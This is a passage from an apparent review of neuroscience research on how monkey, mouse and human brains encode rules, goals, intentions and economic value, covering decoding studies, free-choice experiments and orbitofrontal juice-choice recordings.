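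The monkeys only had to keep their eyes on the center of the screen, and looking away ended the trial. As training went on, they increasingly ended the trials that would bring no reward, which showed that they were learning the rule.

The first experiment included 376 neurons in the lateral prefrontal cortex. The researchers moved the electrodes before every session to find new cells, and they divided the sessions into four stages of learning. In the first stage, a linear decoder could recover color, shape and XOR, as in the tetrahedron. By the last stage, decoding of color, shape and width had become less accurate, while decoding of XOR had not changed significantly. Average accuracy over all 35 even splits also fell.

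Individual neurons changed in the same direction. At first, their sensitivities to color, shape and XOR seemed randomly scattered. Later, the population came closer to what the researchers call minimal selectivity, in which neurons respond strongly only to XOR. A decoder trained to recognize XOR in some conditions also became much better at recognizing it in others.

But the change was only partial. The first principal component is the direction along which average activity varied most across the four color and shape conditions. Its share of the variance rose from 0.466 to 0.581. That share would be 0.333 for a perfect tetrahedron and 1 for a perfect line, so the monkeys' activity moved toward a line but remained far from it.

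It may also be wrong to call the surviving signal a rule. In this experiment, the XOR of color and shape determined whether a reward was coming, so the neurons may have been signaling an expected reward or preparation to drink it, as Wójcik and colleagues acknowledge.

They addressed this partly by reanalyzing older recordings of four monkeys before and after they learned to report whether two shapes matched. Matching is also an XOR rule, and correct answers earned a reward whether or not the shapes matched. The activity again moved toward minimal selectivity.

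*Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action* describes a similar compression within single trials. As monkeys compared two numbers, prefrontal activity changed from a detailed code for the numbers to a low-dimensional code for "same" or "different" that also worked for new pairs.

### New colors, same rule

In their second experiment, Wójcik and colleagues added two colors, pink and khaki, and recorded 356 more neurons. One new color followed the same rule as blue, under which squares brought a reward, and the other followed the same rule as green. The researchers call these two rules contexts. They focused on the period after the color appeared but before the shape did, when the monkey could not yet know whether a reward was coming. Expected reward therefore could not explain any difference between the contexts.

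The four colors can also be split evenly in three ways: by context, by whether they are old or new, and by the XOR of the two. Only context helped predict the reward. Over the four stages of learning, decoding of the other two splits got worse, while decoding of context stayed about the same.

Neurons carried information about the context from the start, but they came to encode it in a similar way for both pairs of colors. In the first stage, a neuron's preference between blue and green did not predict its preference between pink and khaki (correlation −0.15, not significant). In the last stage, the correlation was 0.37. Decoders trained on one pair of colors also got better at identifying the context from the other pair, until they did about as well as decoders trained and tested on the same pair.

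The signal for the XOR of color and shape carried over to the new colors almost immediately. Wójcik and colleagues suggest this was because the shapes were familiar. The signal may instead have reflected expected reward, which the XOR still predicted in this experiment.

### What drove the change

In the first experiment, the monkeys' prefrontal activity became lower-dimensional even though they did not need to generalize to new stimuli. Practice with one rule seems to have been enough to cause this change. The resulting code may have helped with the new colors, since the monkeys were better at ending unrewarded trials in their first three sessions with these colors than in their first three with the original ones.

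One possible cause is the energy cost of neural firing. In the table of three neurons, the four conditions produce a total activity of 6. Silencing neurons 1 and 2 would cut this to 2 without affecting XOR. Wójcik and colleagues trained artificial networks of 400 units to predict the reward while minimizing

L = H(p, z) + (λ / 2n) ‖r‖²

Here H(p, z) measures how far the network's predictions z are from the correct answers p, ‖r‖² is the sum of the units' squared firing rates, n is the number of units and λ sets how strongly firing is penalized. When λ was 0, the units kept a random mixture of sensitivities. Responses to color didn't improve the predictions, but nothing removed them. When λ was 20, the networks developed minimal selectivity, because responses to irrelevant features increased the loss.

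These networks show that a penalty on firing could produce the change, but not that it did so in the monkeys. The researchers gave the networks XOR as a ready-made input, so the model explains which signals a population would keep but not how it computes them. They also note that noise or a different starting point could lead to similar codes. If a penalty on firing drove the change, total activity should fall with learning, but the researchers standardized each neuron's firing rate within each session, so their analysis can't test this.

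The training schedule may matter as much as the cost. These monkeys practiced a single task structure for about five weeks, and the width of the shapes was irrelevant throughout. In many other studies, a feature matters in some blocks of trials but not others, so the animal has a reason to keep representing it. Bernardi and colleagues' monkeys had to keep switching between contexts, and their prefrontal activity stayed high-dimensional even though they were experts. Wójcik and colleagues suggest that an animal with several conflicting tasks might need a high-dimensional code to keep them apart.

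The results are therefore good evidence that the prefrontal cortex can develop a compact, shared code for one rule, but much weaker evidence that learning to generalize centralizes an animal's goals. The researchers didn't silence any neurons, so it's unclear whether the monkeys used the XOR signal when they looked away, or whether another region could have replaced it.

### Parts that several tasks share

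A brain that learns several tasks could build a separate code for each or reuse some parts. In *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces*, Tafazoli, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2025) trained two monkeys on three overlapping tasks. In the shape task, the monkeys judged an object's shape and answered by looking to the upper left or lower right. In the color task, they judged its color and looked to the upper right or lower left. In the combined task, they judged color but answered with the eye movements from the shape task. The task changed without a cue once a monkey was doing well enough.

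A decoder trained on lateral prefrontal activity to identify color in the color task also worked in the combined task, even though the same color required a different eye movement. A decoder trained on eye movements in the shape task also worked in the combined task. The two tasks in each pair therefore shared a subspace, a set of directions in the population's activity that carries one kind of information. During the combined task, color appeared in its shared subspace about 63 milliseconds before the response appeared in the shared response subspace. On individual trials, the strength of the color signal predicted the response signal that followed.

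The code for eye movements generalized in all five regions the researchers recorded. The color code generalized more weakly and later in the parietal cortex, the frontal eye fields and the visual cortex of the temporal lobe than in the prefrontal cortex, and it did not generalize significantly in the striatum.

Activity before the object appeared also indicated which task the monkey seemed to expect. In blocks where the combined task replaced the shape task, with the color task in between, the monkeys gradually worked out that color now mattered. Decoding of color rose from 64% to 69%, while decoding of shape fell from 53% to 49%. The color signal was stronger when the task signal was stronger. These changes are small, and the link between the color and task signals is a correlation, but the results fit Miller and Cohen's theory, in which a prefrontal signal strengthens some pathways over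 others. Such a signal would provide shared control over reusable parts, but would not by itself represent the juice the monkeys were working for in all three tasks.

People also seem to reuse parts of tasks. The review *Cognitive Control* describes imaging experiments in which volunteers followed new combinations of familiar rules and responses. Decoders trained on lateral prefrontal activity could identify these components in combinations that were not in the training data.

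But reuse isn't universal. Awan, Mushiake and Matsuzaka (2023), in *Non-overlapping sets of neurons encode behavioral response determinants across different tasks*, recorded from the posterior medial prefrontal cortex as monkeys did two versions of a reaching task, and found that largely separate neurons carried the relevant information in each. Tafazoli and colleagues point out that shared codes let learning in one task help with another, as also happens in artificial networks trained on many tasks, while separate codes reduce interference. They had reason to expect separate codes after months of training, and suggest that their monkeys kept shared ones because the animals had to keep working out which task was in effect.

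### Neurons that track progress toward any goal

The most general code of this kind was found in mice. In *A cellular basis for mapping behavioural structure*, El-Gaby, Harris and colleagues (2024) trained mice to visit four locations in a nine-location maze in a repeating order (A, B, C, D, then A again), with water as the reward at each. Each new task changed the locations but kept the loop. After many tasks, the mice had learned the loop itself, not just a set of routes. When they reached D for the first time in a new task, they often took the shortest route back to A, although they had never made that trip in that task.

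In the medial frontal cortex, 74% of neurons tracked the mouse's progress toward its next reward. One neuron might fire just after the mouse left a reward, another halfway to the next and another shortly before arrival. Each neuron fired at the same stage of progress wherever the reward was, so its firing stretched or compressed to fit the distance. Speed, elapsed time and distance traveled didn't explain the pattern.

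These neurons carry a signal that is shared across goals and indicates how near a goal is, not which goal the mouse is pursuing. Some also fired more on one leg of the loop, such as the trip from B to C. When the locations changed, only 24% of these neurons kept the same preferred leg, about the 25% expected by chance, but 78% kept it in a later session with the original locations.

El-Gaby and colleagues propose that the neurons form many small memory buffers, each tied to one event, such as getting water at location 1. The event starts activity moving around a ring of neurons, and the activity advances with the mouse's progress through the task rather than with time. One neuron fires at the event, a second fires one reward later, a third two rewards later, and so on. After four rewards, the activity is back where it began, which biases the mouse to return to location 1. Several rings run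 at once, one for each step of the route, so together they hold the whole sequence of upcoming steps, though no single neuron or ring does.

The buffers explain why neurons seem to fire on different legs in different tasks. A neuron that always fires two rewards after location 1 will fire on a different leg when location 1 comes at a different point in the order. When the researchers aligned each neuron's activity to its preferred event, 39% of neurons kept the same timing in a task held out of the analysis, compared with 25% expected by chance. This supports the model but doesn't explain most of the neurons. In another test, a neuron's activity at its usual point in the loop predicted whether the mouse would later return to the event tied to that neuron, even after the researchers accounted for the mouse's previous ten choices.

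A more centralized design can reproduce some of the same behavior. In *Schema-based active inference supports rapid generalization of experience*, Van de Maele, Verbelen and colleagues (2026) built a model in which an upper level stores the abstract loop and a lower level handles navigation. A separate mapping links A, B, C and D to places in the maze. When the places change, the model has to relearn only this mapping. The model adapts quickly to new mazes and develops units that resemble the mice's goal-progress neurons.

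The recordings are some evidence for separate buffers over one central loop. If a central loop guided the mice, its labels might shift between tasks, but all its neurons should shift together. But only about 29% of pairs of neurons kept the same relationship across tasks, slightly more than the 25% expected by chance. Small groups of neurons did shift together, as separate buffers would. A central loop could still exist in a region that El-Gaby and colleagues didn't record.

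Studies of people have also found such abstract structure in different brain areas. *An abstract relational map emerges in the human medial prefrontal cortex* found signals in that region that reflected the relationships between objects, regardless of which objects they were. In *Abstract rule generalization for composing novel meaning recruits a frontoparietal control network*, Zheng, Garvert and colleagues (2025) taught 30 people an artificial language. Having seen that "good-kla" meant "bad", for example, participants had to work out that "short-kla" meant "long". The researchers had predicted that the rules would involve the medial prefrontal cortex and the hippocampus, but found them in a network of frontal and parietal areas on both sides of the brain.

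## Reading hidden intentions and upcoming choices from the human brain

Surgeons rarely have a medical reason to put electrodes in a person's brain, so most studies of human intentions use functional MRI. Each voxel contains too many neurons to show what any one of them is doing. But two intentions may produce slightly different patterns of activity across many voxels, and a program called a pattern classifier can learn to tell them apart.

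In *Reading Hidden Intentions in the Human Brain*, Haynes, Sakai and colleagues (2007) used a classifier to study eight people doing arithmetic. When the word "select" appeared, the participant privately chose to add or subtract. After 2.7 to 10.8 seconds, two numbers appeared, followed two seconds later by four possible answers: the sum, the difference and two wrong answers. The participant's answer therefore revealed the earlier choice. The answers appeared in random positions, so participants could not prepare a particular finger movement during the wait.

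### Training and testing a classifier

The classifier was a linear readout like those in the previous section, with voxels in place of neurons. Suppose one voxel has a signal of 3 when someone intends to add and 1 when they intend to subtract, while its neighbor has the reverse. The average of the two voxels is always 2, which reveals nothing. Subtracting the second voxel from the first gives 2 for adding and −2 for subtracting, so a classifier with weights of 1 and −1 can identify the intention. (Researchers use the same method, under the name "linear probe", to look for variables inside language models.)

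With many voxels and few examples, a classifier can often find weights that separate its training examples even if the scans contain only noise. Researchers therefore have to test it on scans that weren't used to train it. Haynes and colleagues scanned each person in eight runs of 32 trials. From each run they estimated one pattern for adding and one for subtracting. They trained a classifier on the 14 patterns from seven runs, tested it on the two from the eighth, and repeated this until every run had served as the test. This procedure is called cross-validation. The classifier's accuracy is its average score over the eight tests.

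Guessing between two equally likely options gives an accuracy of 50% on average, but with only 16 test patterns per person, luck can produce a much higher score. Guessing would get at least 11 of 16 right about one time in ten if the tests were independent. The training sets overlap, so the tests aren't independent, and *The Decoding Toolbox (TDT)* therefore warns against using the standard coin-flip formula. One alternative is a permutation test, in which researchers shuffle the labels, repeat the whole analysis many times and count how often the shuffled data give an accuracy at least as high. Haynes and colleagues instead tested whether accuracy was above 50% across their eight participants.

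They trained a separate classifier for each small ball of voxels in the prefrontal cortex, a method called a searchlight. The best accuracy during the wait was 71%, in the medial prefrontal cortex. Accuracy was lower but still above chance in several lateral prefrontal areas. Overall activity in the medial area was the same for both intentions, so the information was in the pattern across voxels, as in the two-voxel example.

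The 71% accuracy is the highest score from many brain locations, and picking the highest tends to overstate accuracy. Each test pattern also combined about 16 trials, so the figure doesn't mean that a scan could reveal a single private choice 71% of the time.

### Choices decoded before people report making them

In *Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain* (2008), Soon, Brass and colleagues looked for signs of a choice before the person was aware of making it. Participants watched a stream of letters that changed every half second. Whenever they felt the urge, they chose a left or right button, pressed it at once, and then reported which letter had been on the screen when they decided. On average, they pressed a button 21.6 seconds into a trial, and they usually reported deciding within the last second before the press.

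In the 12 participants analyzed, activity in two brain regions predicted which button they would press. These were the frontopolar cortex, at the very front of the brain, and an area stretching from the precuneus to the posterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface toward the back. The frontopolar signal appeared 7 seconds before the decision. Because blood flow lags behind neural activity, the neural activity may have started up to 10 seconds before the decision.

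*The Unconscious Formation of Motor and Abstract Intentions* (Soon, 2017) reports that these early predictions were about 60% accurate. Classifiers trained on the motor cortex stayed below 80% even after the button press, when the two hands produced clearly different levels of activity. The paper also describes a repeat of the experiment with a stronger scanner, which again found a signal about 7 seconds ahead, but in the left frontopolar cortex instead of the right.

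In a third experiment, first published in 2013, 17 participants decided in their own time whether to add or subtract the next two numbers they saw. Using brain activity from four seconds before the reported decision, classifiers predicted the choice with 59.5% accuracy from the medial frontopolar cortex and 59.0% from the region around the precuneus. They could not predict from either region which hand the participant would answer with. After the decision, classifiers decoded the choice with 64.2% accuracy from the angular gyrus, a parietal area that helps people recall arithmetic facts.

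In both the button and arithmetic experiments, the regions that predicted what people would choose differed from those that predicted when they would choose. Activity in the pre-supplementary motor area, which helps prepare actions, predicted timing in both experiments, and in the button task so did activity in the supplementary motor area (SMA) behind it. Activity in frontopolar cortex and the precuneus did not reveal much in advance about when a decision would come.

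### Single neurons in patients

Some people with severe epilepsy have electrodes implanted so that doctors can find where their seizures begin. In *Internally Generated Preactivation of Single Neurons in Human Medial Frontal Cortex*, Fried, Mukamel and Kreiman (2011) recorded from 1,019 units in 12 such patients. A unit is a single neuron or a small cluster that the electrode can't separate. The patients watched a clock hand go around, pressed a key whenever they felt like it, and reported where the hand had been when they first felt the urge. On average, they placed the urge 193 milliseconds before the press.

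In the medial frontal lobe, 17% of units changed their firing in the 400 milliseconds before the reported urge, compared with 8% in the temporal lobe. Some fired more as the urge approached and others fired less. A classifier using 256 units from the supplementary motor area and the area just in front of it was over 80% accurate 700 milliseconds before the urge.

This accuracy isn't comparable with Soon and colleagues' 60%, because the two classifiers predicted different things. Fried and colleagues' classifier distinguished activity shortly before an urge from activity a second or two earlier. It predicted that a patient was about to act, and the main task allowed only one action. The analysis also pooled the 256 units from different patients as if they belonged to one brain. In one session with 37 units recorded together, accuracy was 73% half a second before the urge.

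Three more patients could choose which hand to use. Just 83 units were enough to predict the hand well above chance. A classifier trained to detect an approaching urge on right-hand trials also worked on left-hand trials, and its weights were very different from those of the classifier that identified the hand. The signal that an action was coming was therefore shared across actions and largely separate from the signal for which action it would be.

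### How much information a given accuracy carries

Accuracy percentages make weak predictions look stronger than they are. If two choices are equally likely and the classifier makes both kinds of error equally often, a prediction with accuracy p carries

information = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits about the choice. A perfect prediction carries 1 bit and a guess carries none. At 60%, the formula gives 1 − 0.442 − 0.529, or about 0.03 bits. In other words, the prediction removes only 3% of the uncertainty about the choice, a score of 0.03 on Pohl and colleagues' measure of sensitivity.

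| Experiment | What the classifier predicted | When | Accuracy | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haynes and colleagues | Add or subtract | While waiting, after choosing | 71% | 0.13 |
| Soon and colleagues | Left or right button | 7 seconds before awareness | About 60% | 0.03 |
| Soon | Add or subtract | 4 seconds before awareness | 59.5% | 0.03 |
| Fried and colleagues | Urge approaching or not | 0.7 seconds before awareness | Over 80% | Over 0.28 |

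These figures describe the classifier's output, so the brain could hold much more information than the table suggests. The figures for the three imaging experiments are also based on patterns estimated from several trials, and a single trial would usually reveal less.

Predictions are more accurate closer to the action. Salvaris and Haggard (2014), in *Decoding Intention at Sensorimotor Timescales*, trained 12 people to imagine movements and then decoded from their brain rhythms whether they intended to move the left or right hand. Accuracy was over 83%, or about 0.34 bits of information, on timescales of less than a second. *Timing and awareness of movement decisions* reports that functional MRI predicts choices several seconds ahead with 55% to 60% accuracy.

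### Could the classifier be reading the previous choice?

People are bad at choosing randomly. Martin Lages and Katarzyna Jaworska argued in 2012 that this could explain the early predictions. If someone tends to switch buttons, a trace of the last press in the scan would help predict the next one, even if the brain had not begun to prepare it.

Soon and colleagues had argued that their participants chose almost randomly, because the lengths of their runs on one button followed an exponential distribution. But that distribution only requires the chance of switching to stay the same however long a run has lasted, so someone who switches 63% of the time would also produce it. The researchers had also scanned only people whose left and right presses were roughly balanced in a pretest, which people who tend to alternate are more likely to pass.

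Soon acknowledges that a person's previous choice alone predicted the next one more accurately than the brain scans did. Its accuracy was 62% to 64%, and 63% corresponds to about 0.05 bits of information.

This doesn't mean that the classifier was reading the last choice, however. Suppose the last choice predicts the next with 63% accuracy, and a classifier identifies the last choice with accuracy a. Its accuracy for the next choice would be

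0.63a + 0.37(1 − a)

assuming that the two kinds of error are independent. To reach 60%, a would have to be about 88%. The classifiers couldn't do that well from the motor cortex even just after a button press, let alone from a faint trace many seconds later.

Soon, Allefeld and colleagues (2014), in *Predictive brain signals best predict upcoming and not previous choices*, also tested the objection directly by relabeling each trial with the previous choice and rerunning the analysis. Accuracy was not significantly above chance in any of the predictive regions. *Decoding the contents and strength of imagery before volitional engagement* used a similar check in a study of what people were about to imagine, and found no sign of carryover from the previous trial. A leftover scanner signal therefore seems an unlikely explanation. The early activity could still reflect a habit or a memory that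 influences the next choice, and Soon accepts that earlier choices must affect later ones somehow.

### Early activity as accumulating noise

Another objection accepts that the early activity is real but denies that it is an intention. Long before these experiments, researchers had found a slow electrical buildup over the middle of the head, called the readiness potential, that begins about two seconds before people move of their own accord. Many took its onset to be the start of motor preparation, or even an unconscious decision to move. Aaron Schurger and colleagues proposed in 2012 that it may instead be mostly random fluctuation. In their model, a quantity x changes at each small time step Δt:

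new x = x + (I − kx)Δt + noise

The term I is a weak, steady push to move, which comes from the instruction to press a button at some point. The term kx is a leak that pulls x back down. Together they hold x a little below a threshold until the noise carries it over and the person moves.

Researchers measure the readiness potential by aligning many trials at the moment of movement and averaging the recordings that precede it. In the model, x is always rising just before it crosses the threshold, but earlier it could have been rising or falling. The average is a smooth ramp that starts well before the movement, even though no decision had been made when the ramp began. *Neural Oscillations and the Initiation of Voluntary Movement* explains that this account places the decision about 150 milliseconds before the movement, close to when people report becoming aware of it.

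Fried and colleagues' results fit this account fairly well. They too suggest that the urge arises when the combined firing of medial frontal neurons crosses a threshold, and their classifier would detect a climb toward the threshold whether noise or an earlier decision caused it. In *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action*, Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues (2018) found that electrical activity became more similar from trial to trial before people acted, and more so when they chose the timing themselves than when they acted on instruction. This pattern, which the simplest version of the model doesn't predict, suggests some consistent preparation, perhaps a reduction in the noise itself.

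The model was built to explain when people move, so it doesn't directly explain how a scan could predict left or right. But a random fluctuation favoring the left button could make a left press slightly more likely without any commitment to it, and we would then expect a scan to predict the choice weakly. Soon thinks random activity is a less likely explanation over periods as long as seven seconds. However, Schurger (2018), in *Specific Relationship between the Shape of the Readiness Potential, Subjective Decision Time*, points out that noise in the brain is correlated over long periods, so a bias could persist. An accuracy of 60% is consistent with either a weak bias or a firm intention that the scanner picks up poorly.

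### Why the prefrontal cortex is hard to decode

The scanner may well pick up prefrontal signals poorly. *Medial frontal cortex activity predicts information sampling in economic choice* notes that classifiers are far less accurate in the prefrontal cortex than in the visual areas at the back of the brain. One possible reason is that prefrontal neurons with opposite preferences are mixed closely together. If every voxel has equal numbers of "add" and "subtract" neurons, its total activity will be the same for both intentions, even if each neuron is highly selective. In human scans, the study didn't clearly find the differences between prefrontal regions that single-neuron recordings had shown in monkeys.

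Decoding accuracy can depend heavily on the instrument. In 2025, *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* reported attempts to decode whether people were seeing a face from the left, right or front, with chance at 33%. In areas toward the back of the brain, accuracy was about 95% with implanted electrodes and about 45% with functional MRI. Combining trials raised the electrode figure, so the instrument doesn't explain the whole gap. Neither method could decode the view from the prefrontal cortex, but participants didn't need it for their task, so we can learn little about intentions from this result.

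Low decoding accuracy is therefore weak evidence that an area doesn't encode an intention, and higher accuracy in one area doesn't mean that the intention is encoded mainly there. Haynes and colleagues' 71% accuracy in the medial prefrontal cortex could reflect a coarser arrangement of neurons than in the lateral areas, rather than a larger role.

A successful classifier can also mislead researchers about what neurons represent. *The Role of Prefrontal Cortex in Working Memory* gives the example of the retina, where a classifier could in principle work out the orientation of a line even though no individual neuron there represents orientation. The retina's response to the image contains this information, but later parts of the visual system still have to extract it.

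### Where an intention is held

By the four tests for a centralized objective, human intentions are readable, but only weakly when the choice is still seconds away. The classifiers also decode something narrower than a goal. "Add" is a task rule and "left" is an action, while participants may simply have wanted to do what the experimenter asked.

The evidence is mixed on whether the brain encodes an intention the same way in different situations. Wisniewski, Goschke and Haynes (2016), in *Similar coding of freely chosen and externally cued intentions*, found that a network of frontal and parietal areas represented intentions similarly whether people had chosen them or been instructed to adopt them. In *The effect of context and reason on the neural correlates of intentions*, classifiers could identify an intention across different reasons for choosing it, but not across different contexts.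 For almost every region and condition, the data gave weak to moderate evidence that the code did not carry over between contexts.

The brain area that encodes an intention also changes as a person goes from planning to acting. In Haynes and colleagues' experiment, the medial area encoded the intention during the wait, but once the numbers appeared, an area farther back encoded it instead. Activity in the frontopolar cortex predicted choices about both button presses and arithmetic, but Soon notes that different neurons within it may have been responsible for each.

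The decoding experiments only recorded brain activity, so none of them tested whether the brain uses these signals. Fried and colleagues cite an experiment in which electrical stimulation of the parietal cortex gave patients an urge to move. This is evidence that stimulating the parietal cortex can cause an urge, but it doesn't show that ordinary intentions start there, and it doesn't concern the frontopolar cortex.

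The results also give little reason to expect that the brain stores intentions in a single place. Activity in frontal and parietal areas predicted the same choice several seconds ahead, while activity in areas involved in preparing movement predicted its timing. The frontal and parietal signals could be copies of each other, or each could do a different job. To find out, researchers would have to silence one area and see whether people could still form an intention and keep it until it was time to act.

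## Neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex that track value

A rule or an intention specifies what to do, but not how much the result is worth to the person or animal acting. The best-known evidence that single neurons track this value comes from experiments in which monkeys chose between juices. Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad reported the first of these in 2006. On each trial, they offered a monkey two juices in varying amounts, one on each side of a screen, and recorded from neurons in the central part of the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC) while the monkey chose by moving its eyes.

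### Measuring value from choices

Monkeys like some juices more than others, but they will take a juice they like less if there is enough of it. Harvard Gazette's *Transitivity the orbitofrontal cortex and neuroeconomics* (2007) gives the example of a monkey that generally prefers grape juice to apple juice. If the monkey takes the grape only half the time when offered one unit of grape or three of apple, it values one unit of grape juice as much as three units of apple juice.

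Researchers seldom hit the point of indifference exactly, so they estimate it by fitting a curve to hundreds of choices. Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa (2022), in *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, used a formula that, apart from a term for the order of the offers, amounts to

probability of choosing B = Φ(c + s × ln(b / a))

Here a is the amount of the preferred juice, A, and b is the amount of the other juice, B. The function Φ turns any number into a probability, and 0 into 50%, so the monkey is indifferent when the part in brackets is 0. This happens when b/a equals exp(−c/s). If c is −3.5 and s is 4, that ratio is 2.4, so one unit of A is worth 2.4 units of B. This monkey would choose three units of B over one of A about 81% of the time, and two units of B over one of A about 23% of the time.

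The number s measures how consistent the monkey's choices are. If c and s were both half as large, one unit of A would still be worth 2.4 units of B, but the monkey would choose the three units of B only 67% of the time.

### Three groups of neurons

Once researchers know the relative value of the juices, they can put every offer on one scale and see what each neuron's firing follows. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai (2011), in *Orbitofrontal Cortex and the Computation of Subjective Value*, describe three groups of cells from the 2006 experiment. Offer value cells track the value of one of the two juices, whether or not the monkey chooses it. Chosen value cells track the value of whichever juice the monkey chooses. Chosen juice cells distinguish only which juice it chooses, regardless of the amount. If one unit of A is worth 2.4 units of B, the variables take these values, measured in units of B:

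| Offer | Offer value A | Offer value B | Chosen juice | Chosen value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1A or 1B | 2.4 | 1 | A | 2.4 |
| 1A or 2B | 2.4 | 2 | A | 2.4 |
| 1A or 3B | 2.4 | 3 | B | 3 |
| 1A or 6B | 2.4 | 6 | B | 6 |
| 2A or 3B | 4.8 | 3 | A | 4.8 |

If offered 1A or 3B, the monkey should usually choose B, for a chosen value of 3. Over the first four rows, a cell that tracks the offer value of A should fire at a steady rate, while a cell that tracks the offer value of B should change its rate with every row. A cell that tracks chosen value should stay steady until the monkey switches to B. The switch also separates value from volume, because between the second and third rows the amount the monkey drinks rises from one unit to three, but the value of the drink rises by only a quarter.

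Padoa-Schioppa and Assad found that three variables explained the neurons' activity significantly better than alternatives such as the total value of the two offers or the difference between them. These were the value of an offered juice, which juice the monkey chose, and the value of the chosen juice. The value signals did not depend on whether a juice appeared on the left or the right, or on which way the monkey had to move its eyes to get it, so they represented the values of juices rather than actions. Because a decision starts with the offer values and results in a chosen juice with its own value, Padoa-Schioppa proposed that the decision takes place among these cells.

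Other experiments classify the neurons somewhat differently. In *Neurons in the monkey orbitofrontal cortex mediate reward value computation and decision-making*, Setogawa, Mizuhiki and colleagues (2019) showed monkeys two pictures in sequence, each representing a reward. When the second picture appeared, many OFC neurons encoded the difference in value between the two rewards, a variable that had explained OFC responses poorly in the 2006 study.

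A common currency should apply to more than juice. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai describe experiments in which OFC activity reflected how long a monkey would have to wait for its juice, how likely the juice was to arrive and how much effort it took to get. In an experiment by Watson and Platt, male macaques gave up some juice to look at pictures of females' hindquarters, and OFC neurons tracked the values implied by that trade. Since a picture has no taste and doesn't quench thirst, a response to the physical properties of juice can't explain this result.

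### The same value whatever the alternative

In *The representation of economic value in the orbitofrontal cortex*, Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2008) gave monkeys choices between different pairs of juices. Neurons that encoded the value of one juice typically did so in the same way whichever other juice was offered, a property called menu invariance. This suggests that the neurons track the value of that juice itself rather than how it compares with the alternative.

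Menu invariance would explain why most choices are consistent. An animal that always chooses the option with the higher menu-invariant value can't choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, because A would have to be worth more than itself. A monkey that made these choices could still be comparing values if they changed with the menu, so that A was worth 5 next to B but only 2 next to C.

Padoa-Schioppa and Cai point out that carefully designed experiments can lead people into loops of this kind. In those experiments, either menu invariance breaks down or something besides these values affects the choice.

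### New juices, same roles

The brain can't set aside neurons for every good an animal might encounter. Xie and Padoa-Schioppa (2016), in *Neuronal Remapping and Circuit Persistence in Economic Decisions*, replaced both juices offered to a monkey halfway through a session. One neuron tracked the value of kiwi punch in the first half and of apple juice in the second. Another fired strongly when the monkey chose lemon Kool-Aid and, after the switch, when it chose grape juice.

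The researchers compared 504 neurons from these sessions with 255 from sessions in which the juices stayed the same. Most offer value cells remained offer value cells, and the other two groups also kept their roles. Replacing the juices did not significantly change how often neurons kept their roles.

Neurons associated with the preferred juice in the first pair mostly became associated with the preferred juice in the second, so two neurons that had supported the same choice generally still did.

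In another experiment, monkeys chose between juices A and B in the first half of the session and preferred A. In the second half they chose between A and a new juice, C, and preferred C. Cells that had tracked A generally switched to C, even though A was still available, and cells that had tracked B switched to A. The cells seemed to track a juice's rank rather than its taste. Xie and Padoa-Schioppa can't rule out other explanations, partly because they always offered the preferred juice in a smaller range of amounts.

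These results can be reconciled with menu invariance. The earlier experiment mixed the pairs together, so every juice stayed relevant throughout, whereas Xie and Padoa-Schioppa changed the pair for a whole block of trials. Remapping makes the code harder to interpret from outside, because someone who had learned to read the value of kiwi punch from these cells would unknowingly be reading the value of apple juice after the change.

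### The same firing rate for different values

The values on offer can vary enormously. A person might choose between ice creams in the morning and between cars in the afternoon, but a neuron can fire only so fast. OFC neurons cope by adjusting to the range of values available, as in this formula from Padoa-Schioppa (2010):

firing rate = baseline + F × (value / range of values)

F is the difference between a neuron's lowest and highest firing rates. If F is 16 spikes a second and values run from 0 to 4, each unit of value adds 4 spikes a second. If values run from 0 to 8, each unit adds 2, so 8 extra spikes a second would mean a value of 4 instead of 2. Padoa-Schioppa's data included 937 offer value responses, recorded with ranges from 2 to 10 units, and F did not differ significantly between ranges. According to Padoa-Schioppa and Cai, neurons start to adjust to a new range from one trial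 to the next but seem to need at least 10 to 20 trials to adjust fully.

This adjustment could distort choices. If juice A's values run from 0 to 4 and juice B's run from 0 to 8, a unit of value adds 4 spikes a second to A's cells and 2 to B's. A circuit that compared firing rates alone would pick an offer of A worth 1 over an offer of B worth 1.9. *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* reports that changing the range of values did not change monkeys' preferences, and concludes that the decision circuit corrects for the adjustment. The rest of the circuit therefore has to take the current range into account before it can compare one offer value cell's firing rate with another's.

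### Altering values with electric current

If the circuit makes this correction, stimulating both groups of cells equally should bias a monkey's choices toward the juice with the wider range. In the example above, 2 extra spikes a second from stimulation would amount to half a unit of value for A but a whole unit for B.

Ballesta and colleagues reported a test of this kind in 2020, which provides much stronger evidence than a correlation. Monkeys saw two offers in sequence while the researchers passed a current of 25, 50 or 125 microamps through the OFC during one of them. The current biased the monkeys' choices, and the bias depended on the ranges of the two juices. It also changed how much the monkeys favored the first or second offer. Ballesta and colleagues attribute both effects to extra firing in offer value cells.

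At 125 microamps, stimulation during the second offer also made choices less consistent. A monkey can compare the offers only once the second appears, so the current may have disrupted the comparison. But a current that strong could have affected nearby fibers that connect other parts of the brain.

In their 2022 study, Ballesta and colleagues stimulated the orbitofrontal cortex of monkeys with only 5 to 15 microamps. In 42 sessions with stimulation during the second offer, the monkeys' choices became less consistent (s fell in the formula for choices), but the relative value of the juices, exp(−c/s), stayed about the same. Stimulation during the first offer, in 49 other sessions, did not make choices less consistent. The monkeys made no more errors, responded no more slowly, and were no more likely to favor one side or repeat their last choice.

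Ballesta and colleagues conclude that the OFC helps to compare values as well as to represent them. They reach this conclusion by ruling out other explanations, but one is hard to exclude completely. The current might have added noise to the signal representing the value of the offer on the screen. After the first offer, that signal could have recovered before the monkey needed it, but after the second it had less time to recover.

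### Choosing with a damaged or silenced OFC

Researchers have to damage or silence the OFC to find out whether an animal needs it to choose. Padoa-Schioppa and Cai report that monkeys with damage to the central OFC keep choosing a food they have just eaten their fill of, while monkeys with damage to the medial OFC, the lateral prefrontal cortex, the anterior cingulate cortex or the hippocampus do not. Damage to the amygdala, a structure deep in the temporal lobe, also impairs these choices. Like OFC neurons, amygdala neurons carry offer value, chosen value and chosen juice.

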